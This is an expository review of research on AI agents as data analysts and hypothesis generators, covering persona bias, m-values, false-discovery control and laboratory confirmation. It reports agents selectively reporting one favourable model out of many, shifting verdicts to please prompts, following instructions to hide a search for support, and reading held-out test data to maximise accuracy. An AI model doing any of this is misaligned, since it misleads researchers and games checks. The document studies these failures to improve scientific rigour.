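Miao and colleagues compared the immigration results with those of 42 human teams that had analysed the same survey. Teams favouring immigration and teams opposing it differed by an average of 2.8 percentage points in their estimates of how much welfare support changes with each additional percentage point of immigrants. The agents differed by 2.0 points, which is 72% of the human gap when calculated before rounding. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years, the agents still differed by 0.8 points, so a large part of the gap can arise without any real pattern in the data.

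The logs show that the opposing agents had nearly identical results in the first round. When an anti-immigration agent and a pro-immigration agent got similar negative estimates, the first treated them as evidence, while the second suspected they reflected differences between countries and changed its model. Pro-immigration agents also came to prefer data on the flow of immigrants, which tended to give positive results, over data on the number already living in a country, which tended to give negative ones. The gap between the two sides' results widened over the ten rounds, and again when each agent chose its main finding.

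Miao and colleagues stress that no persona included an instruction to look for a particular result. The prompts were still fairly strong. The pro-immigration persona included an instruction to approach the analysis from a pro-immigration perspective, and the instructions for every round began with a reminder of it.

### What reviewers could see

Miao and colleagues gave reviewers a summary of each analysis like one found in a paper. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of 160 reports (86%). Human reviewers with PhD-level statistical training judged 40 of the reports, with three reviewers per report, and a majority passed 31 of them (78%).

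The reviewers found most of the reports acceptable but often disagreed about which ones. The AI's verdict matched the human majority on 28 of 40 reports, or 70%. Two reviewers who passed 86% and 78% of reports at random would also agree about 70% of the time.

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes between false findings caused by a lack of skill and those caused by motives other than following the evidence. Reviewers can detect a lack of skill from a summary of an analysis. But even perfect reviewers would have missed the main problem here, because the summary described one sound analysis and didn't mention the 99 models the agent left out.

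### The agentic bootstrap and the m-value

Miao and colleagues propose to measure how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could reasonably have run. Their agentic bootstrap gives the same data to agents with positive, negative and neutral personas, records every model they fit, and removes those that fail review. The m-value (short for "multiverse value") is

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of results at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it)

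A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and considers other data that might have arisen. An m-value keeps the data fixed and considers other analyses.

For the immigration question, 60 agent runs produced 4,392 models that passed review, 71% of which gave negative estimates. The middle 95% of results ranged from 5.3 standard errors below zero to 2.9 above. Of the 897 results the human teams had reported, 13.5% had m-values below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the agents' collection. Miao and colleagues see this excess as a sign of selective reporting by the humans. That is plausible, but about 20% of the human results came from types of model that the agents never used, so some may be unusual only because people and agents work differently.

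The m-value depends on which personas the researcher includes. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding an extremely anti-immigration persona could make an extreme negative result look ordinary, without any change to the data or analysis. A low m-value doesn't show that a result is false, and a high one doesn't show that the agent reported it impartially. The immigration finding that GPT-6-Luna favoured when it looked significant, for example, had an unremarkable m-value of 0.23.

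The two methods address different problems. Replay corrects the p-value of one analysis for the way the agent chose it, but a corrected p-value of 0.03 doesn't show whether another reasonable analysis would reverse the conclusion. The m-value can show this, but it doesn't measure the evidence against the null hypothesis.

The m-value is cheaper. Each run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. The whole collection of runs cost about $100 and can be reused for every claim on the same question. At the same price per run, the 240 replays used for each real dataset in the tests above would cost about $400, and the 3,000 for the restaurant study about $5,000. These replay costs are rough estimates because the models and tasks were different.

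### Agents told to find support

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports the largest experiment on how instructions affect AI agents' analyses, with 4,946 analyses by four language models. The agents tested one hypothesis on each of three datasets, about red cards in football, AI help for programmers, and television news and political views. The researchers specified the quantity to estimate and used five versions of the prompt. One was neutral, one called the hypothesis implausible and one called it plausible. The other two told the agent to search for the analysis that best supported the hypothesis, and the stronger of these also told it to hide that instruction from the reader.

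The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the strongest request for support than under the sceptical prompt, depending on the dataset. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. Miao and colleagues report that an earlier study by Samuel Asher and colleagues, *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (2026), also found that explicit prompting inflated estimates but suggestive wording alone had little effect.

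The larger persona effect that Miao and colleagues found may come from their design, which required 100 models per agent and repeated the reminder in every round. The employment trials show that an agent can also be highly selective about which analysis it reports without any stated belief, if the prompt asks for a compelling finding and leaves that choice to the agent.

Bertran and colleagues also used an AI auditor, which read the full record of each run, including code and intermediate results. It rejected 21% to 23% of the runs with neutral or mildly worded prompts and more than half of the runs whose prompts told the agent to search for support. Removing the rejected runs reduced the effect of the prompts but did not eliminate it. The auditor and the reviewers in the persona study used different criteria, so their rejection rates aren't directly comparable, but searching is much easier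 to spot in a full record than in a summary.

An agent can also change its conclusion without changing any statistics. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an experiment in which wording that invited confirmation raised the share of verdicts supporting a hypothesis from 10% to 90%. The agent kept the same statistical analysis but left out rules for reaching a verdict. Correcting the p-value would not prevent this, so readers need to compare the agent's conclusion with its numbers.

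### Complete logs and changing models

One reply to these concerns is that agents are easier to check than people. An agent's log can show every model it fitted, and anyone with the data, the prompt and the same software can run the agent again. Human researchers rarely record the analyses they abandon. Bertran and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their prompts along with their code and data.

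This is an advantage only if researchers disclose every run. Someone who runs an agent 20 times can publish one complete and accurate log and delete the other 19. Replaying the published run would correct for the agent's choice of analysis but not for the researcher's choice of run. Logs can also be incomplete, since the GPT models return only summaries of their reasoning. A replay also requires the same model, which a company may later change or withdraw.

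Another reply is that newer models may behave better. Gunsilius and colleagues found respondents assigned to the wrong countries in the data file, so they rebuilt it and repeated the immigration experiment. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, they got nearly the same result as Miao and colleagues. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, the persona effect disappeared, and no agent reported a significant result in the direction of its assigned belief. They also cite a study by Owen Queen and James Zou, which found that most published results about language models weaken or vanish within 15 months.

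The rates of 54% to 98% may go out of date just as quickly. But GPT-6-Luna, which ignored its persona, also reported significant findings in 98% of the employment trials. Improvement on one test is therefore weak evidence of improvement on another, and researchers would have to measure selection again for each new model and type of prompt. They can avoid this by specifying the whole analysis in the prompt before the agent sees the data, or by testing the agent's finding on data it has never had access to.

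## When AI systems generate and test hypotheses in bulk

An agent that analyses one dataset may try a few hundred models. Some AI systems also generate the hypotheses and can test thousands of them. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, gives the example of a system that tests 2,000 hypotheses overnight. If none were true, about 100 would still pass a threshold of 0.05 by chance.

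Human time used to limit how many hypotheses could be tested. A collider analysis usually takes a student or postdoctoral researcher years, but *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents complete one in about ten hours on a $200-a-month subscription. The cost of laboratory experiments has not fallen nearly as fast. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that as the cost of generating hypotheses approaches zero, the backlog will shift to laboratory experiments.

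### Ten thousand hypotheses

Suppose an AI system tests 10,000 hypotheses, of which 1% are true. At a threshold of 0.05 with 80% power, it finds 80 of the 100 true effects and makes 495 false discoveries. The table shows the results for the same data at stricter thresholds, assuming two-sided tests and true effects of equal size.

| Threshold | Power | True effects found | False discoveries | False share |
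|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% | 80 | 495 | 86% |
| 0.001 | 31% | 31 | 10 | 24% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% (about 0.00006) | 11% | 11 | 0.6 | 5% |
| Bonferroni (0.000005) | 4% | 4 | 0.05 | 1% |

Lowering the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.001 removes 485 false discoveries but loses 49 true ones. Restoring 80% power at 0.001 takes about 2.2 times as much data per hypothesis.

Better hypotheses would also help. The next table keeps the total at 10,000 and changes the share that is true.

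| Share true | True and false at 0.05 | False share | True and false at 0.001 | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 and 500 | 98% | 3 and 10 | 76% |
| 1% | 80 and 495 | 86% | 31 and 10 | 24% |
| 10% | 800 and 450 | 36% | 312 and 9 | 3% |
| 36% | 2,880 and 320 | 10% | 1,125 and 6 | 0.6% |

For the false share to fall to 10%, 36% of the hypotheses must be true at the 0.05 threshold, but only 2.8% at 0.001. Tightening the threshold therefore lowers the false share as much as making the hypotheses 13 times more likely to be true, although the tests then detect fewer than half as many of the true effects.

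Testing more hypotheses produces more false discoveries, even if the share of discoveries that are false stays the same. Suppose a human team tests 100 hypotheses, of which 10 are true, at a significance threshold of 0.05. If it detects 8 of the true ones, it also gets an average of 4.5 false discoveries. An AI system that tests 10,000 hypotheses, with the same proportion true and the same detection rate, produces 450 false discoveries, though any one of its findings is as likely to be true as one of the team's. To bring the number back to 4.5 at the same threshold, about 99% of its hypotheses would have to be true. Anyone who has to deal with the whole output, such as a journal or a laboratory, therefore needs a stricter threshold or a second test.

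There is little evidence on what share of AI-generated hypotheses is true. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system that proposed about ten ideas for improving a published machine-learning method, of which one worked. People had rejected some of the others before testing. One success in ten is compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%, which covers almost the whole table.

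### AI systems in collider physics

*The FERMIACC* (Agrawal, Craig and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads a collider paper and invents new particles to explain an excess in the data. One agent proposes a theory, a second criticises it and a third repairs it. Standard physics software then simulates the collisions the theory predicts, and the system compares them with the published data.

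The first test case for FERMIACC was the 750 GeV excess of 2015, which turned out to be a chance fluctuation. The system produced several workable explanations for it, as physicists had done in more than 500 papers at the time. It also proposed new explanations for two excesses in CMS four-jet events, each with a local significance of 3.9 sigma, and for a 2.8-sigma ATLAS excess in events with two jets and an electron. For both four-jet excesses, it set the coupling to gluons too low, so the predicted signal was too small.

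These explanations don't make the excesses any more significant. The agent picks the particle's mass to match the bump, and a fit sets the signal's height, so good agreement is nearly guaranteed. A theory built this way can be tested only through its other predictions. For example, one proposed explanation of the 750 GeV excess predicted two extra jets at small angles to the beam, which the ATLAS search had neither required nor excluded.

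Testing those other predictions brings back the problem of multiple tests. If the system proposes 200 theories for one excess, and physicists test a different prediction of each at three sigma, there is a 24% chance that at least one passes by luck. Physicists can correct for this only if they know there were 200 theories. FERMIACC keeps earlier proposals in a database, which could supply much of the count, but Agrawal and colleagues use it to check that new proposals are original. They don't report how many theories the system tried or correct for the number.

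The agents that Moreno and colleagues first demonstrated in March 2026 instead make one measurement per run, named in a short prompt. Claude Code plans and carries out the analysis on archived data from CMS or from ALEPH and DELPHI, two experiments at the collider that preceded the LHC. The agents work on simulated data first, then on a random 10% of the real data, and stop there until a person approves the full unblinding.

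Nine measured values could be compared with published ones, and eight agreed within two sigma. The ninth, the width of the Z boson, was 3.4 sigma too low. A deviation that large would occur by chance among nine values less than 1% of the time. In its report, the agent traced the deviation to an imperfect correction for how efficiently the analysis selected events.

The agent still changed its analysis after unblinding. For Higgs bosons decaying to two tau particles, the first unblinded result was 0.34 ± 1.20 times the rate the Standard Model predicts. The agent then replaced an arbitrary assumption about one background with a measurement it had already made but left out of the fit, and the result became 1.20 ± 1.13. The new method is better, and both values agree with the prediction. But if the first result had been 1.20, the agent might not have looked for the problem, which is how the free-quark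 experimenters went wrong.

Each run has one specified measurement, so there is no list of hypotheses to count. The system also logs failed approaches, so a reader can see much of what the agent tried. Physicists who used such agents to search hundreds of spectra for new particles would still have to add up the tests across all runs.

*HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the agents' uncertainties are right. The researchers gave agents one public simulated dataset on which to develop an analysis, then froze the resulting program and ran it on between 10 and 40 "sealed worlds", simulated experiments with different hidden true values and detector errors. An agent that has memorised the Higgs boson's mass as 125 GeV will be wrong in a world where it is 115 GeV, and a world may contain no signal.

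The score rewards precision but penalises results that lie farther from the truth than their stated uncertainty allows. Gemini 4 Argon did best, averaging 60% of the score of expert analyses, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 38% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 31%. Results varied widely between sessions. On the Higgs mass task, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 49%, but its best session reached 89%.

The agents understated their uncertainties far more often than they overstated them, which is the more dangerous mistake in a bulk search. If an agent reports half the true uncertainty, a 2.5-sigma fluctuation looks like five sigma. In 10,000 tests of false hypotheses, that agent would report about 62 five-sigma discoveries, while a correct analysis would be expected to report 0.003. Correcting for the exact number of tests would not help much, because any such correction starts from p-values that are already wrong.

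None of the three projects reports how many hypotheses it tried in a form that readers could use to correct the significance of an excess. This omission is common outside physics too. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 AI research systems and found that 83% released their code but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Without the traces, readers can't work out how many attempts came before the published result.

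### Software that enforces an error budget

Sargsyan does not let the agent keep count of its own tests. The agent can test a hypothesis only by calling a function that calculates the threshold, makes the decision and updates the record. The function uses LORD, a method related to α-investing, so the error budget grows after a discovery and shrinks during a run of tests without one.

Sargsyan compared this with a fixed threshold of 0.05 in a simulation of 2,000 hypotheses, 10% of them true. The last row of the table is a calculation from the same assumptions.

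| Method | True effects found, out of 200 | False discoveries | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 for every test | 128 | 90 | 41% |
| Enforced budget, deciding after each test | 58 | Fewer than 1 | 1.1% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, after all the tests | 79 | 4 | 4.5% |

The budget nearly eliminates false discoveries but misses 71% of the true effects, partly because it has to decide on each result as it arrives. If nobody acts on an overnight run's results until morning, applying Benjamini-Hochberg to all of them together finds about a third more true effects, as long as the system does not use earlier results to choose later hypotheses.

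The budget also depends on valid p-values. Sargsyan tested five ways of improving a wine classifier using the common t-test on overlapping splits of the data, and three passed even the strict thresholds. None passed a valid test on separate data. When there was no real difference, the t-test gave a false alarm 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. But the valid test had too little data to be very informative, and it missed one of the three that does improve the classifier, rescaling the measurements.

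Another risk is that the agent reads the test data while building its model. Sargsyan gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a prompt for writing programs that rewarded only accuracy on the test data and told it to load any test data it could find. Every working program read the test data file. When Sargsyan ran the same programs in a sandbox without the file, none could read it. Programs written with an ordinary prompt never tried to read the file. The main software does not yet use this sandbox.

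Each hypothesis needs its own held-out data because the agent proposes new hypotheses after seeing earlier results. This is the most demanding requirement, since 10,000 held-out examples split among 2,000 hypotheses would leave five for each. Even then, a researcher could get around the system by starting a new run with a fresh budget.

### Tests designed to refute a hypothesis

Instead of limiting the number of tests, a system can test each hypothesis harder. POPPER, the system in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), takes its name from Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that a scientific claim must be open to tests that could prove it wrong. It works as follows:

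1. An agent derives a consequence that should appear in the data if the hypothesis is true.
2. A second agent tests for that consequence and calculates a p-value.
3. The system converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier rounds.
4. It accepts the hypothesis if the product gets large enough (20 for a 5% error rate). Otherwise it designs another test or gives up.

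One standard way to convert a p-value into an e-value is e = 0.5/√p. P-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.05 become 5, 2.5 and 2.2, and their product is 28, which is enough to accept the hypothesis. A single test would need a p-value of about 0.0006 to be enough on its own.

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) reports that POPPER validated hypotheses about as well as bioinformaticians with PhD-level training, in much less time. It also describes a false positive in which an agent found a real statistical association between a genetic variant and a gene's activity in one type of white blood cell, and wrongly took it as evidence for the main hypothesis. POPPER's error guarantee covers the statistical tests, but a language model judges whether passing them supports the hypothesis.

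The guarantee also applies to one hypothesis at a time. If POPPER tested the 10,000 hypotheses in the earlier example with a 5% error rate for each, it could still accept up to 495 false ones.

Fa and Culjak want researchers to publish every AI-assisted claim together with their best attempts to refute it. To show why, they gave two agents the same NHANES data on vitamin D and depression, and told one to find an association and the other to find none. Both had to make defensible choices. The first reported that depression scores fell as vitamin D rose (p = 0.0006), while the second reported no association (p = 0.855).

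The two results conflict less than the p-values suggest. The first agent estimated that the depression score, on a scale from 0 to 27, was 0.045 points lower for each additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D. The second agent's analysis was less precise, and its 95% interval, from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher, includes the first agent's estimate.

The proposal has this weakness too. An agent trying to refute a claim can always choose a test with too little power to detect anything. Repeated attempts to refute claims will also eliminate true ones. If a true claim faces ten independent checks and has a 10% chance of failing each by chance, there is a 65% chance that it fails at least one. A refutation attempt is informative only if the researcher decides beforehand what result would count against the claim and has enough data to detect it.

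Fa and Culjak argue more broadly that reanalyzing a survey cannot separate some explanations. For example, diet may explain the link between vitamin D and depression in NHANES, and many checks rely on poor measures of diet. A trial that gives vitamin D to people chosen at random would show whether the vitamin itself affects depression, because diet could not influence who received it.

### Searches for patterns in AI models

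Researchers also use AI agents to study how other AI models behave. An agent might look for dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. It sends prompts, notices a pattern in the answers and reports it. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried several such methods and tested each reported pattern on 100 new prompts. They estimated that between 40% and 95% of the patterns were false.

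They then had the agent use half the prompts to find patterns and the other half to test them, and used the e-value version of Benjamini-Hochberg to select which patterns to report. This lowered the false discovery rate to around the 10% target, but the methods found 36% fewer real patterns on average with the same number of prompts.

This procedure loses power partly because researchers must fix a maximum number of hypotheses in advance. If they allow for 100 and the agent tests only 20, a single discovery needs an e-value of 1,000 instead of 200. They can't use the actual number afterwards, because an agent that sees the evidence could stop proposing hypotheses as soon as a false one looks strong, and the count would then depend on luck.

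Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, weakens that link by limiting the information the agent receives. When the agent chooses the next hypothesis, it has only a rough indication of how each earlier one is doing, such as whether its e-value has passed 50, and it never receives the target model's answers. The system also stops testing a hypothesis after a few rounds or once its e-value reaches the cap. These limits allowed Madras and colleagues to calculate how much the remaining dependence might raise the error rate and correct for it. On five tasks, DISCO found more real patterns than the other methods with the same target, though its guarantee has about a 3% chance of failing in a given run.

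Anyone can get new data for these searches by sending another prompt, which is an unusual advantage. For physics, *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) lists controlling false discoveries across many types of anomaly as an open problem, because the tests share data and have systematic uncertainties.

### Confirmation on new data

Researchers can confirm hypotheses on new data without counting the original tests, because the new data played no part in choosing the hypotheses. This is true even if the agent didn't log some tests or would have run others had the original data been different.

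In the example with 10,000 hypotheses, the first round leaves 575 candidates, of which 80 are true. Testing each on new data at a significance threshold of 0.05 with 80% power leaves, on average, 64 true candidates and 25 false ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.001, with enough data to keep the power at 80%, still leaves 64 true candidates but reduces the false ones to 0.5 on average.

If every hypothesis needs its own measurements, the strict second round adds about 13% to the data collected in the first. Testing all 10,000 hypotheses at 0.001 with 80% power would require about 120% more data than the first round. That would find 80 true effects rather than 64, but with 10 false ones.

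The second dataset has to be independent of the first. In *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics*, Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a supervised agent develop an analysis on a small simulated sample, then froze the definitions and ran it on 200,000 events. The larger sample reused the smaller one's random seeds, so it contained some of the same events, and they do not call the result an independent replication. The development sample may have been too small a share of the total to matter much. But using new seeds in a simulation takes no extra effort, so there is no reason to reuse the old ones for a confirmation.

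### More candidates than experiments

Suppose the laboratory can test only 50 of the 575 candidates. If it picks them at random, about 7 will be true, and with 80% power it will confirm 5 or 6. If it picks the 50 with the smallest p-values, about 35 will be true, and it will confirm about 28. When experiments are scarce, strict screening leads to more confirmed discoveries, even though it discards more true effects at the first stage.

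The next table shows what happens to the best 50 candidates if the AI system tests ten times as many hypotheses.

| Hypotheses tested | True effects among them | True in the best 50 | False in the best 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 35 | 15 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 49 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 21 | 29 |

If the additional hypotheses are as likely to be true as the first 10,000, almost all of the best 50 are true. If none of the additional ones are true, the laboratory wastes more than half its experiments. The break-even point is about 220 true effects in 100,000, so the share of hypotheses that are true can fall from 1% to about 0.2% before the larger search does harm.

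This assumes that every p-value is valid. If one test in 1,000 has a bug or a data error that produces a tiny p-value, a search of 10,000 hypotheses has about 10 such tests, which take about 10 of the 50 places. A search of 100,000 has about 100, enough to fill all 50. Researchers therefore need to check the top candidates for errors, starting with the most significant, before sending them to the laboratory.

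Computer checks can help screen AI-generated hypotheses. *When AI Does Science* (2025) tested three hypotheses from Kosmos, an AI research system, about the effects of radiation on cells and tumours. It compared them with simple models of what chance would produce, with mixed results. Such tests are cheap compared with laboratory work, but they can only remove weak hypotheses.

### Results from the laboratory

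Few laboratory tests have been reported, but some have succeeded. In 2009 Ross King and colleagues reported that Adam, a robot system that predates language models, had proposed and tested 20 hypotheses about which yeast genes produce certain enzymes. Twelve were confirmed at the 0.05 level, compared with one expected by chance alone. Ding and colleagues note that such systems recorded their hypotheses in machine-readable form, so others could count them.

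In 2025, Robin, a system built on language models, proposed that ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, might treat dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. When human scientists tested the drug on retinal cells, the cells became better at clearing debris, but only a clinical trial can show whether it helps patients.

A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California, shows how automated confirmation can fail. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 of the 58 new inorganic compounds it attempted. Its software identified each product from its X-ray pattern. The following year Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined the patterns and concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials. Many of the products were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than predicted. The experiments were real, but repeating them with the same software would have produced the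 same mistakes. Other scientists had to identify the products in a different way to catch them.
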